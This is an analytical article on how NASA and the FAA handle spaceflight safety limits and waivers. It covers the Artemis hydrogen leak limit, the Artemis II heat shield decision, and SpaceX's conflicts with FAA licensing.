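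NASA will find it harder to refuse to fly crews on Starliner if it no longer has Dragon as an alternative. SpaceX plans to retire Dragon by 2030, and Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) reported that managers want Starliner to be ready to serve the commercial stations that will follow the International Space Station. In May 2026 NASA arranged for up to six more Dragon missions, which should keep a second capsule available during Starliner's first crewed flights. Once Dragon retires, grounding Starliner could leave the United States without a capsule of its own to reach the commercial stations.

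## Artemis I waivers and the hydrogen leak limit

Managers cleared Starliner to launch with a helium leak because they judged it harmless. NASA's Moon rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), leaked hydrogen before each of its first two flights, but in this case engineers had a numerical limit and a gas detector to measure the leak against it. NASA raised that limit from 4 percent hydrogen to 16 percent between Artemis I, which flew without a crew in November 2022, and Artemis II in April 2026. It also made three smaller exceptions before launching Artemis I.

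### Three exceptions in 2022

Before the four main engines start, cold propellant has to flow through them for hours to bring them within a set range of temperature and pressure. On 29 August 2022, NASA scrubbed its first launch attempt after a sensor indicated that one engine was not cooling properly. Engineers soon traced the problem to a faulty temperature sensor, according to *Fuel leak on Artemis 1 moon rocket may take weeks to repair*. Aviation Week reported that NASA then decided to bypass the sensor and try again on 3 September. NASA kept the temperature limit but reinterpreted the reading, which it could do without anyone else's permission because the criterion was its own.

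NASA had missed an earlier chance to find the bad sensor. On 20 June, during a wet dress rehearsal (a practice countdown with real propellant), a hydrogen leak forced the team to skip the engine cooling. *Artemis 1 launch team overcomes obstacles to complete WDR test objectives* (Sloss, 2022) describes how operators masked the engine criteria in the ground launch sequencer. They could not mask the same checks in the rocket's own software, which stopped the count a fiftieth of a second after starting its sequence. The team had expected the stop, and NASA declared the rehearsal complete, so the first full attempt to cool the engines at the pad came on launch day.

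The second exception concerned the batteries in the flight termination system, which destroys the rocket if it veers off course. The batteries were originally certified for 20 days, and an extension to 25 ran out on 6 September. To launch in late September or early October, NASA needed the certification to last at least 45 days. The decision belonged to the Eastern Range, the Space Force organisation responsible for public safety during Florida launches. *NASA teams take SLS through fueling test to inform launch date* (Gebhardt, 2022) reports that NASA sent documents to the Range to argue that the batteries still met their certification. If the Range refused, the rocket would have to return to its assembly building for a retest. Spaceflight Now's *NASA completes cryogenic tanking test on Artemis 1 moon rocket* predicted that this would delay the launch until the second half of October or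 November.

The Range agreed to the extension, but Hurricane Ian forced NASA to move the rocket indoors before it could use the extra time. By 2026 technicians could replace these batteries at the pad, Aerospace America reported, so managers no longer had a reason to seek a waiver for a delay of a few weeks.

The third exception followed Hurricane Nicole, which hit the rocket on the pad in November. The wind stayed just under the rocket's design limit of 85 miles an hour, so NASA did not have to waive that limit, but it did have to assess the damage. NASASpaceflight (2022) reported that one of the redundant data lines from the hydrogen connection had given odd readings since the storm, and technicians were still working on it three days before launch. The storm had also torn a strip of caulk from a seam near the Orion capsule. The Mission Management Team accepted both problems. For the data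 line, it relied on the remaining source of data. For the caulk, it relied on an analysis which found that any more coming loose was unlikely to cause critical damage. The caulk needed a proper analysis because debris had destroyed Columbia, although Artemis I put no crew at risk.

Gebhardt notes that the management team formally discusses waivers two days before launch and usually accepts them. By then, hundreds of people are already preparing for the launch, and anyone who objected would have to stop it. The Range made its decision separately, and NASA had to wait for it.

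### Why the limit was 4 percent

Liquid hydrogen enters the SLS near its base, through a connection called the tail service mast umbilical. A plate on the ground equipment meets a plate on the rocket, and two hydrogen lines pass through them. An 8-inch line fills and drains the tank, while a 4-inch line carries away hydrogen that has cooled the engines. The fittings must stay sealed at the temperature of liquid hydrogen and then pull apart at liftoff. Their seals are pressure-assisted, meaning the hydrogen helps push them tight.

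Hydrogen can leak into the cavity between the plates. Helium flows through the cavity to displace the air, and an instrument samples the gas to measure how much hydrogen it contains.

The 4 percent limit, which NASA had also used for the Shuttle, is the lowest concentration at which hydrogen can burn in air. Tom Clark, the launch team's lead engineer for the core stage's propellant tanks, told NASASpaceflight that it was "a very, very conservative number". A mixture that thin would burn only in almost perfect laboratory conditions, and the helium in the cavity left little oxygen for combustion.

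The table gives the highest readings reported at the connection. The 2022 figures come from Sloss, Gebhardt, Spaceflight Now and NASASpaceflight. The 2026 figures come from Bergin (2026), in *Artemis II*, and from Aerospace America.

| Date | What the team was doing | Highest hydrogen reading | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2022, rehearsal | Starting the flow through the engines | 3.9% | 4% | An operator lowered the pressure in time |
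| 3 September 2022, launch attempt | Filling the tank | 8% | 4% | NASA scrubbed the launch |
| 21 September 2022, fuelling test | Filling the tank at the fast rate | 7% | 4%, or 10% for up to five minutes while troubleshooting | The team let the seal warm up, then resumed |
| 21 September 2022, fuelling test | Pressurising the tank | 5% | 4%, with a brief excess allowed | The leak eased without intervention |
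| 2 February 2026, rehearsal | Filling the tank at the fast rate | About 16% | 16% | The team paused, then filled the tank |
| 3 February 2026, rehearsal | Pressurising the tank | Above 16% | 16% | The count stopped at T-5:15 |

Clean Hydrogen Partnership's *Hydrogen leak delaying launch of a space rocket*, an entry in a European database of hydrogen accidents, lists a mistaken command and a damaged seal as possible explanations for the leak on 3 September. Someone commanded the wrong valve, and for a few seconds the pressure in the fuel line rose to three times the acceptable level. Technicians later found a dent about a hundredth of an inch across in the seal. The replacement seal leaked at almost the same rate on 21 September, which suggests that a damaged seal was not the whole problem.

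Engineers had learned in ground tests years earlier that they could often stop a leak by halting the flow, letting the seal warm up and trying again at a lower pressure. They had written this into their procedures. On 21 September it worked well, and the reading stayed below 1 percent for the rest of the fast fill.

### From 4 percent to 16

The 10 percent allowance in that test was the first relaxation of the hydrogen leak limit. It had a ceiling and a time limit, and it let engineers see whether a leak would settle if they waited. NASA also considered using it on launch day.

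Clark said the team had come across 2011 tests, in a setting similar to the cavity, in which the mixture did not become flammable until it contained about 16 percent hydrogen. By February 2026 NASA had made 16 percent the limit for the Artemis II countdown. According to Aerospace America, launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson told reporters that an outside test agency had tried to ignite hydrogen, "and at 16% you could not". The matching figures suggest that NASA relied at least partly on the 2011 work.

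The two descriptions imply different margins. If the mixture starts to become flammable at 16 percent, as Clark said, a limit of 16 percent leaves no margin. If testers had tried and failed to ignite a 16 percent mixture, it becomes flammable at some higher concentration, and there is a margin whose size we can't determine from the quotation. The old limit of 4 percent was a quarter of Clark's figure, and NASA could have kept some of that margin by choosing 10 or 12 percent.

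Hydrogen that escapes from the cavity into open air can still burn at 4 percent. John Honeycutt, who chaired the management team, said the result could be a small flame that goes out by itself "or something much worse than that". A reading of 15 percent is therefore acceptable under the new limit only while the helium is flowing and the leak stays between the plates.

### The rehearsals of February 2026

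NASA began fuelling the Artemis II rocket on 2 February. The hydrogen reading stayed within limits while the tank filled slowly, then climbed when the team switched to the fast rate. Bergin reports that it reached 12 to 16 percent and tripped the limit, while AmericaSpace's *What Happened at Artemis-2 Wet Dress Rehearsal, and What is Next* gives 12 to 14. NASA's *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal* (2026) reports that the team stopped the flow twice because the leak exceeded the limit. The team used the warming procedure from 2022 and eventually filled the tank, though a smaller leak remained.

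The team then started the last ten minutes of the count. As they pressurised the tank for flight, the leak rose sharply and the clock stopped at T-5 minutes 15 seconds. *NASA had 3 years to fix fuel leaks* (Dinner, 2026) attributes the stop to the ground launch sequencer, but Blackwell-Thompson said an operator called the cutoff. NASA gave up the February launch dates.

Lori Glaze, a senior NASA official, called filling the rocket on the first try "a tremendous success." The higher limit made that possible. At 12 to 14 percent, the leak was about three times the old limit and above the temporary 10 percent allowance of 2022.

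Technicians separated the plates at the pad and replaced the seals around both lines. On 12 February the team partly filled the tank to check the new seals, but a fault in the ground equipment reduced the flow of hydrogen, NASA reported, so the test was less demanding than a real countdown. NASA also added half an hour to each of two planned holds, which gave engineers more time to deal with a leak before it put the schedule at risk.

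The second rehearsal, on 19 February, reached T-29 seconds as planned. In a statement quoted by SpaceNews' *NASA completes second Artemis 2 fueling test*, NASA said that hydrogen concentrations "remained under allowable limits". The limit had risen from 4 percent in 2022 to 16 percent, so concentrations could have exceeded the old limit. Fortune (2026) reported no significant seepage, which suggests that the new seals had largely solved the problem. A blocked helium flow then delayed the launch until 1 April. The crew returned safely on 10 April, according to NASA (2026).

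### Was NASA right to raise it?

Several things count in favour of the change. NASA had test data from conditions like those in the cavity, and a physical reason to expect that the old limit was too strict there. It made the change between missions, without the pressure of a launch day. NASA also enforced the new limit. When the leak exceeded it, NASA stopped a rehearsal it badly wanted to finish and lost a month. In 1985, by contrast, NASA kept flying the Shuttle after damage to a booster O-ring reached almost twice the calculated maximum.

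But NASA had had the 2011 results for more than a decade, and its engineers came across them only after the old limit had begun to cause them problems. The tests may still be right, but NASA was looking only for evidence that would support relaxing the limit. The research flights behind the lightning rules were a better model, because the agencies tightened one limit in response to the data before they relaxed others.

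The old limit was also useful for detecting faulty seals. A reading of 7 percent in the cavity may be too low to burn, but it indicates that the seal isn't working properly. In February 2026 the team carried on with a leak of 12 percent or more, and the same connection leaked much faster when the pressure rose. The Shuttle's rule requiring four working fuel sensors had a similar unplanned benefit, since it exposed a faulty connector. NASA could have set 16 percent as the limit for stopping a countdown and used a lower figure to trigger an inspection of the seal. Even that would not catch everything, because on 21 September 2022 the reading was below 1 percent for most of the filling and still reached 5 percent when the team pressurised the tank.

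The strongest complaint, made by Dinner, is that the leak came back in the same place after more than three years. Honeycutt said it had "caught us off guard", while administrator Jared Isaacman said the fuelling problems were not surprising, according to KWBU. Isaacman's view fits the record better, because NASA had replaced seals several times in 2022 without learning for certain why they leaked.

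Aerospace America reported that after Artemis I, NASA engineers redesigned a valve and a flexible hose that had leaked during that campaign, and neither leaked in the first 2026 rehearsal. The engineers had also tested individual valves and seals, though Honeycutt said such tests could reproduce only part of what happens on a complete rocket. Associate administrator Amit Kshatriya suspected that vibration during the slow trip to the pad had contributed to the problem, and a test of a single seal would not reproduce that vibration.

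Hydrogen leaks also grounded the Shuttle fleet for months in 1990, partly because a supplier had been testing seals with liquid nitrogen, which is warmer than liquid hydrogen and has larger molecules. The Space Review reported that Isaacman blamed the SLS leaks on the long gap between launches. That is plausible, because teams get little practice if they fuel a rocket only every three years, but the gap also gave NASA time to redesign the connection.

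Isaacman did not promise a redesign until February 2026, after the second round of leaks (Hometown Stations). By November, NASA was testing a fitting with two seals (Aerospace America, *NASA tests redesigned SLS fitting meant to prevent hydrogen leaks*, 2026). It planned a test fueling of the Artemis III rocket around the end of the year, before a launch in summer 2027 (Aerospace America, *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III*, 2026).

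The evidence supports a limit above 4 percent, but less clearly one as high as 16 percent. Raising the limit also made it easier to keep using a connection that engineers did not fully understand. If the new fitting holds leaks to around 1 percent, NASA could lower the limit again with little downside and regain an earlier warning of a bad seal.

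## The Artemis II heat shield

Besides the hydrogen leak, Artemis II had a known problem with its heat shield. The shield on its Orion capsule was nearly identical to one that had come back from Artemis I in 2022 with pieces missing, and this time four astronauts would be relying on it. Engineers understood this fault better than they understood the leaks. But the shield was already on the capsule, and NASA chose to keep it and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

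### How the shield is meant to work

Orion returns from the Moon at nearly 25,000 miles an hour, and the air it compresses can heat its outer surface to about 5,000°F. The shield is ablative, meaning it protects the capsule by wearing away. *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) describes its material, Avcoat, as an epoxy resin with silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. When the resin gets hot, it breaks down into char and gas. The gas carries heat away as it escapes, and the char gradually erodes. The shield works only if the gas can escape through the char.

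On the Apollo capsules, workers injected Avcoat by hand into the cells of a honeycomb. NASA used the same method for an Orion test flight in 2014. *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft* (Wattles, 2026) reports that seams between the honeycomb sections cracked during manufacture and that the Avcoat was weaker than expected. For the Artemis missions, NASA switched to 186 separate blocks, each about 1.5 inches thick, which are easier to make and test.

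Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who spent two decades as a NASA researcher, thinks the switch was a mistake. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), he writes that Apollo's engineers chose the honeycomb because they knew that solid blocks would crack and that the cell walls would stop cracks from spreading. He adds that the programme dismissed a formal dissent against the change from engineers at the Johnson Space Center. If he is right, NASA gave up a safety feature because its managers had forgotten its purpose.

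### The damage on Artemis I

The uncrewed Artemis I capsule splashed down on 11 December 2022. The char on its heat shield had cracked and broken off in fragments at more than 100 places, instead of wearing away smoothly as engineers had expected. Some of the holes were over an inch deep.

NASA at first said only that the material "wore away differently than predicted". The public did not see close-up pictures until May 2024, when *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2024) called the damage a significant risk to future crews. A damaged shield might let too much heat through, and the fragments could have hit the capsule hard enough to make a parachute fail. Three of the four bolts that joined the capsule to its service module had also melted more than expected. Hot gas getting in around a bolt could break up the capsule.

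NASA traced the char loss to Artemis I's skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the upper atmosphere to lose speed, uses its lift to climb out, and then makes its final descent. This lets it fly farther before landing. Between the dip and the final descent, the heating outside eased, but heat already inside the Avcoat kept producing gas. Char formed more slowly in the milder heat, and the Avcoat was not permeable enough to let the gas out. Pressure built up until the material cracked and pieces of char came off.

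Some of the best evidence for this explanation came from the shield itself. About 6 percent of its surface was permeable, and those areas did not crack. NASA reported that engineers also took about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 heating tests in eight campaigns. They recreated the flight conditions with an arc jet, which heats a stream of gas with an electric arc, and produced the same kind of cracking. One test block contained both permeable and non-permeable Avcoat, so they could compare the two directly.

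NASA had simulated a skip entry before Artemis I, but at much higher heating rates than the capsule experienced in flight. The higher rates made the test easier to pass, because strong heating quickly forms a porous char that lets the gas escape. A 2019 test showed hints of the problem, but NASA officials later said the result had been ambiguous.

### Keeping the shield

On 5 December 2024, NASA (2024) announced that Artemis II would fly a different entry path with the heat shield already attached to its capsule. Technicians had installed that shield before Artemis I launched. It was slightly worse than the Artemis I shield because it had no permeable areas, a change NASA had made before it knew that permeability mattered.

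*Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) describes several alternatives that managers had considered. They could have kept the crew in low Earth orbit, from which re-entry is slower, or sent a second uncrewed capsule around the Moon. They could also have used the capsule planned for Artemis III, or just its shield, which would have more permeable Avcoat. Amit Kshatriya, by then NASA's associate administrator, told Berger that swapping the capsules would have required too many modifications, partly because only the later one could dock with another spacecraft. He added that NASA was trying to move as quickly as it could.

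Pam Melroy, who oversaw the investigation as deputy administrator, acknowledged that managers sometimes have to trade cost, schedule and performance against each other. NASA also argued that blocks made by a new process would bring their own uncertainties. That is a fair point, but NASA's plan to use such blocks on the next mission weakens it.

The new path was a "lofted" entry, in which the capsule would come down more steeply and rise only slightly after its first dip. The shield would then spend less time in the conditions that had trapped the gas. Berger puts the heating time at 8 minutes, down from 14 on Artemis I, while Marín puts it at 13, down from 20. They seem to be counting different things, but the reductions are similar, at 6 and 7 minutes.

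In exchange, the shield would have to withstand somewhat stronger heating for a couple of minutes. The capsule also became much less able to fly on to a different landing area if the weather turned bad. Its maximum range after entering the atmosphere fell from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, according to *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026).

Of the four ways past a limit, this is closest to a repair, although NASA changed the flight path instead of the heat shield. NASA's Office of Inspector General had warned that a new path could worsen the char loss or cause new failures, so the change needed its own supporting evidence.

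### Four premises

NASA's flight rationale amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Engineers know why the char came off.
2. The new path will reduce the damage.
3. Even with the damage on Artemis I, temperatures inside stayed within limits.
4. If large parts of the shield were lost, the structure underneath would still protect the crew.

The first two are reasons to expect less damage, and the other two are reasons to think the crew would survive if the damage was worse than expected. This made the argument much stronger than the 1986 case for the Shuttle's booster joints, which relied on a doubtful backup seal.

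The first premise had good support. Paul Hill's independent team spent three months reviewing the investigation and agreed with its findings. None of the experts Wattles interviewed disputed that the Avcoat had too little permeability. NASA had computer models and arc jet tests to support the second premise, but it had not flown the new path with this shield. Artemis II would be the first full test.

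The third premise resembles the argument from past success, but it is stronger because it relies on a measured margin. The layer beneath the Avcoat could withstand 500°F, and the highest temperature recorded there on Artemis I was 160°F. The capsule's safe return alone would not have shown whether that layer had been close to failing. Still, the measurement came from one flight and one pattern of damage. A deeper hole, or one that opened earlier in the descent, could have let in more heat.

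To test the fourth premise, engineers ran what they called "what if we're wrong" testing, exposing samples of the base structure to intense heat for 10 seconds to 10 minutes. They concluded that the capsule would stay solid and watertight even if large pieces of Avcoat were stripped away. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who advised the investigation, told Wattles that the designers had not intended the structure as a backup and that NASA was lucky to have it.

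The third and fourth premises concern heat, so they do not cover the danger that debris might disable a parachute. The crew's protection against that danger depended on the new path producing less debris.

In December 2024, NASA said its teams unanimously agreed that the agency "can develop acceptable flight rationale". This committed the agency to a conclusion before anyone had finished the argument for it. William McArthur had objected to the same habit during the fuel sensor dispute of 2007. Earlier in 2024, a NASA official quoted by SpaceNews had said "we either will have flight rationale or we won't", which was better because it left the outcome open.

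### The January 2026 review

Jared Isaacman became NASA's administrator in December 2025 and made the heat shield an early priority. On 8 January 2026 he brought together Hill, senior managers, the engineers who had investigated the heat shield and a few outside experts for a meeting of more than three hours. The outside experts included Camarda and Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who has an advanced degree in materials science. Isaacman also let in two reporters, including Berger, on condition that they did not quote participants directly.

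Olivas sat in on the independent team's meetings in 2024 and thought the team had left some questions unresolved. A few weeks before the January meeting, he said he would be reluctant to fly on Orion. The engineers' presentation changed his mind. He still called it "a deviant heat shield" and expected it to crack, but he thought NASA understood the Avcoat well enough to keep the crew safe.

Camarda was not persuaded, and many of his objections concerned the Crack Indication Tool, a program that NASA used to predict when the Avcoat would begin to crack. According to Camarda, engineers had calibrated it on samples only 4 to 6 inches across, and it could not predict how a crack would grow or when a piece would break off. He also pointed out that the permeability of Avcoat varies by a factor of 1,000 or more within a single block, which makes the gas pressure very hard to calculate. He compared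 the tool to Crater, the program that Boeing's engineers used far outside the range of its test data during Columbia's last flight.

Olivas agreed that the tool could not predict crack growth, but he trusted it because its results matched laboratory tests and it had correctly reproduced the conditions that cracked the Artemis I shield. NASA had also tested full-size blocks, so the comparison with Crater is too harsh. Camarda was right, however, that nobody had tested an entire shield, 16.5 feet across, except in flight.

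Camarda's most specific objection was about timing. NASA attributed the char loss to the lull between the two dips into the atmosphere, but a chart in one of its reports showed that 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first dip, in roughly the first four minutes. The heating on the new path would be similar to that of Artemis I for the first two and a half minutes. Camarda concluded that changing the path "would do little" to prevent the losses. Berger reports that NASA's engineers had worked on the early char loss since the independent review, and Olivas was satisfied with their work.

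Camarda also complained that he had been given one day to read hundreds of pages and was not allowed to present his case at the meeting. Isaacman had announced at the start that he accepted the decision to fly. Berger describes a lively discussion in which Camarda often challenged the presenters and, near the end, thanked NASA's leaders for letting him have his say. Both accounts can be true. The meeting let informed critics examine the engineers' reasoning, and it revealed the tests on the base structure, which NASA had not made public. But it could not work as a safety gate, because the administrator had already made up his mind, as Michael Griffin had before the STS-121 review in 2006.

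Experts who had seen much of the same evidence disagreed about the risk. Scotti did not have strong fears for the crew but told Wattles, "It's not low risk, it's a moderate risk." Dan Rasky, who had worked on heat shields at NASA for more than 30 years, opposed flying a crew and compared the situation to standing near the edge of a cliff in fog. Ed Pope, who runs a company that makes heat-resistant materials, thought the mission would probably succeed but told Scientific American that the chance of the shield failing was between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50.

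Reid Wiseman, the mission's commander, was sceptical at first. By January, two months before the readiness review, he and the rest of the crew supported the plan.

### What the inspectors found

Orion re-entered the atmosphere on 10 April 2026 within one mile an hour of its predicted speed and splashed down 2.9 miles from its target. In its first assessment, NASA (2026) reported that char loss was "significantly reduced" in quantity and size, and that the shield behaved as predicted from arc jet tests.

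On 15 October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed those results. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that the analysis found nine places with char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I. NASA attributed the improvement to the new path. Marín reports that the separation bolts did not show the earlier erosion either, but technicians had added insulation around them, so the new path may not be the only reason.

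| | Artemis I | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | None | Four |
| Permeable share of the shield's surface | About 6% | None |
| Entry path | Skip | Lofted |
| Heating time, according to Berger | 14 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Places with char loss | 103 | 9 |
| Cabin temperature | Mid-70s °F | Mid-70s °F |

In August, engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center began cutting samples from the shield and X-raying its interior. They were still working in October, so they may still find cracks that don't reach the surface.

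### Judging the decision

The crew's safe return is only weak evidence that NASA was right to fly them. Suppose someone thought before the flight that the risk of losing the crew was equally likely to be 1 in 5 (the worst end of Pope's range) or 1 in 1,000. The chance of a safe landing was 80 percent in the first case and 99.9 percent in the second, so the landing raises the probability of the lower risk only from 50 to about 56 percent. If the two possible risks had been 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, the landing would hardly have changed that probability.

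A fatal accident would also have needed careful interpretation. At a risk of 1 in 50, the crew would die on about one flight in fifty, so an accident would not have shown that the true risk was higher.

The condition of the shield is much better evidence, because the two sides had predicted different results. NASA's models and tests indicated that the new path would significantly reduce cracking, while Camarda expected it to make little difference. If the early losses had been as frequent as on Artemis I, and his percentage had held for all 103 places, inspectors should have found about 40 places with char loss from the first few minutes alone. They found nine in total, on a shield that was less permeable than the first. His prediction was wrong, and the second premise of the flight rationale was right, at least for this flight.

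The damage on Artemis II matched what engineers had predicted before launch. This is also the clearest difference from the Shuttle's O-rings, where the damage exceeded the engineers' prediction and NASA kept flying.

The Avcoat held, so the flight did not test the argument that the structure underneath could have saved the crew. Camarda's question about the early losses is also still valid, because NASA's public explanation concentrates on the lull between the dips and does not account for pieces that came off before it. Aircraft filmed the re-entry, and NASA expected the footage to show when the remaining losses occurred.

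The decision to fly was defensible given what NASA knew in January 2026. Engineers had reproduced the failure, measured a large temperature margin and tested what would happen if they were wrong. Managers had done none of this for Columbia's foam. The main weakness of the decision was that the first full test of the new path had people aboard. A second uncrewed flight around the Moon would have avoided that risk, but NASA turned that option down at least partly to save time. The agency also published the independent team's report with most of it blacked out, which made it hard for outsiders to check whether NASA's confidence was justified.

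### The next shields

NASA does not plan to use this shield again. For Artemis III, it has changed how workers load Avcoat into the moulds to make the blocks more uniform and more permeable. The lofted path could not have been a permanent solution, because NASA says crews returning from lunar landings will need the skip entry.

The new blocks will first be tested on Artemis III, due in 2027. That mission will stay in Earth orbit, according to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*, so its capsule will return more slowly than one coming from the Moon. If the shield returns undamaged, engineers will know that the new blocks can survive a milder entry. They will still need ground tests at the lower heating rates that cracked the Artemis I shield, because their earlier tests missed those conditions.

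## Commercial launches under FAA licence

NASA both set the conditions for flying Artemis II and judged whether the heat shield met them. A company that launches its own rocket from the United States needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so officials outside the company decide whether to waive a public safety limit. In 2020 the FAA refused SpaceX a waiver, and SpaceX launched anyway. The FAA also lets companies investigate their own failures, and sometimes lets them fly again before they have found the cause.

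### Risk to the public, not to the rocket

FAA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that a rocket should "fail safely", without harming people who have no part in the launch. The FAA doesn't try to ensure that rockets reach orbit, and it doesn't certify them as it does airliners. GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023) explains that Congress has generally barred the FAA from regulating the safety of crew and passengers. The agency also has a legal duty to promote the industry it regulates.

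Most of the safety rules are in Part 450 of the FAA's regulations, in force since March 2021. They measure risk in expected casualties, the average number of people killed or seriously injured per launch if the same launch took place many times. The table gives the main limits from *Subpart C—Safety Requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Who is at risk | Limit for each launch |
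|---|---|
| The whole public, except people in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites | 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| All workers at neighbouring launch operations | 2 expected casualties per 10,000 launches |
| Any one of those workers | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a hit by dangerous debris |

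A very unreliable rocket can meet these limits. Suppose a rocket has a 50% chance of exploding over open sea, where an explosion would cause an average of 0.0001 casualties. The expected number of casualties is 0.00005, half the limit for the whole public. If the rocket crossed a town where an explosion would injure one person on average, the chance of an explosion there could be no more than 1 in 10,000.

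Part 450 also requires protection against "high consequence events", such as debris falling on a crowd, because a rare disaster can add very little to the expected number of casualties. Suppose a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cause an average of 0.05 casualties if it did. It adds only 0.00005 to the expected number, but 0.05 is 50 times the threshold of 0.001 that Part 450 sets for average casualties if a failure happens. The operator would have to be ready to abort the flight, usually by destroying the rocket, or convince the FAA that the rocket was reliable enough.

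### Rules the operator writes

Part 450 is performance-based, meaning the FAA sets the required result and the operator proposes how to achieve it. For example, an operator that relies on flight abort works out its own limits on where the rocket may go. These must allow for the delay between crossing a limit and ending the flight. If the tracking data become invalid and the rocket could cross a limit, the system must abort the flight. Missing data therefore count against flying, unlike in the Atlas-Centaur 67 countdown.

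Operators also write flight commit criteria, the conditions for liftoff that protect the public from hazards such as a rocket knocked off course by lightning. A company can decide for itself whether to add criteria that protect its payload, but it needs the FAA's approval to change the procedures in its licence.

The operator must appoint a mission director, who gives final approval to launch, and a safety official, who monitors compliance independently and has direct access to the director. The director must ensure that the safety official's concerns "are addressed". That wording is weak because it leaves room for readings like Lawrence Mulloy's in 1985, when he took his duty to "address" the Shuttle's O-ring damage to mean presenting data about it.

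Another, much stronger provision requires the operator to compare the data from each flight with the assumptions behind its safety analysis, and to resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. A rule like that would have required NASA to explain the unexpected O-ring damage of 1985 before flying the Shuttle again. But Part 450 applies this requirement only to analyses of public safety.

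### How waivers work

An operator that can't meet a requirement can petition for a waiver, normally at least 60 days before the waiver would take effect. Most requests therefore come well before the countdown, whereas NASA's managers discussed the Artemis I waivers two days before launch. The petition must explain why the waiver is in the public interest and would not endanger public safety, property, national security or foreign policy. The FAA can even waive the licence requirement itself, but not if anyone will be on board (FAA, 2022). *AST Practice of Publishing Waivers for Public Awareness* sets out the FAA's policy of making waivers public.

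A 2024 notice concerns Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing. Under Part 450, a mission to orbit can use the full public risk limit during launch and again during re-entry, while a suborbital flight has to stay within a single limit from liftoff to landing. Starship's test flights stopped just short of orbit, so the FAA classed them as suborbital, and SpaceX asked for relief from the single limit. Debris from the upper stage would fall in the open ocean between Madagascar and Australia. SpaceX had a good case, because a slightly faster flight would have qualified for separate launch and re-entry limits while posing much the same risk.

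### SN8: launching after a refusal

In December 2020, as SpaceX prepared to launch SN8, its first high-altitude Starship prototype, it asked the FAA for permission to exceed the public risk limit then in force. The request was needed because of what the FAA calls far-field blast overpressure, the pressure wave from an explosion, which can break windows far away. "After the FAA denied the request, SpaceX proceeded with the flight," an agency spokesperson said in Spaceflight Now's *FAA approves Starship test after saying SpaceX violated safety rules*. SN8 exploded on landing, but nobody was hurt.

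The FAA did not disclose the refusal at the time. In February 2021 it announced that SpaceX had violated its licence. SpaceNews reported that the agency had ordered an investigation and suspended testing at the Texas site that could affect public safety until it approved SpaceX's corrective actions. Tangermann's *SpaceX Ignored FAA Warnings Before Massive Starship Explosion* quotes documents in which the FAA criticised "a concerning lack of operational control and process discipline".

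The suspension was short, and the FAA approved the next test less than two months after SN8 flew. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, complained that under the agency's rules "humanity will never get to Mars", according to The Independent. In March, SpaceX had to wait a day to launch another prototype, SN11, because an FAA inspector could not reach the site in time.

The lack of injuries is almost no evidence that SpaceX was right about the risk, because even at ten times today's risk limit, at least 99.9 percent of launches would hurt nobody. The FAA had the independence that the Columbia investigators wanted for NASA's technical authority, and used it to say no. But a refusal works only if the company obeys it or expects a penalty greater than the benefit of launching on time. For a company in a hurry, a pause of a few weeks after the flight may not be a large enough penalty.

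### The 2024 penalties

In September 2024 the FAA (2024) proposed $633,009 in fines over two SpaceX launches from Florida in the summer of 2023. SpaceX had asked in May 2023 to revise the communications plan in its licence. The agency alleged that in June SpaceX launched an Indonesian satellite from a control room the FAA had not approved and skipped a readiness poll required two hours before liftoff. Central Florida Public Media (2024) reported proposed fines of $175,000 for each alleged violation. The other $283,009 was for a July launch in which SpaceX allegedly used an unapproved propellant facility.

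Fortune (2024) reported that Musk called the announcement "More lawfare" and threatened to sue the FAA for "regulatory overreach". SpaceX had 30 days to respond formally. It is unclear whether it paid.

SpaceX had asked for permission to use the new control room and allegedly went ahead without approval, as it had with SN8. The new room may have been as safe as the old one, and frequent launchers have good reason to resent slow approvals. Still, the FAA can no longer rely on any licence terms if operators can decide which ones are only paperwork.

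The fines were also small. Even in the 1990s, a scrubbed launch in Florida could cost more than $1 million, so skipping the poll could have been cheaper than a delay even if SpaceX paid the fines in full. The FAA took 15 months to propose the June fines. An earlier proposed fine had not prevented the alleged violations. In February 2023, a few months before them, the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $175,000 because it had not sent the agency data for checking collision risks before a launch the previous August (FAA (2023)).

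### Companies that investigate themselves

The FAA calls a failed launch a mishap, and GAO counted 50 of them among 433 commercial launches between 2000 and January 2023. None killed or seriously injured a member of the public, but one killed a crew member. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, led the inquiry into that mishap, and the FAA let the companies lead the inquiries into the other 49.

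The company follows an investigation plan that the FAA accepted when it granted the licence. FAA staff can attend the meetings, look at the data and ask for more work, and the agency must approve the final report. The licence stays valid throughout, but the company normally can't launch again until it has taken steps to prevent a recurrence.

On Starship's twelfth test flight, on 22 May 2026, its Super Heavy booster was meant to make a controlled landing in the Gulf of Mexico but hit the water at high speed. Nobody was hurt. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) quotes the FAA's promise to "be involved in every step of the process".

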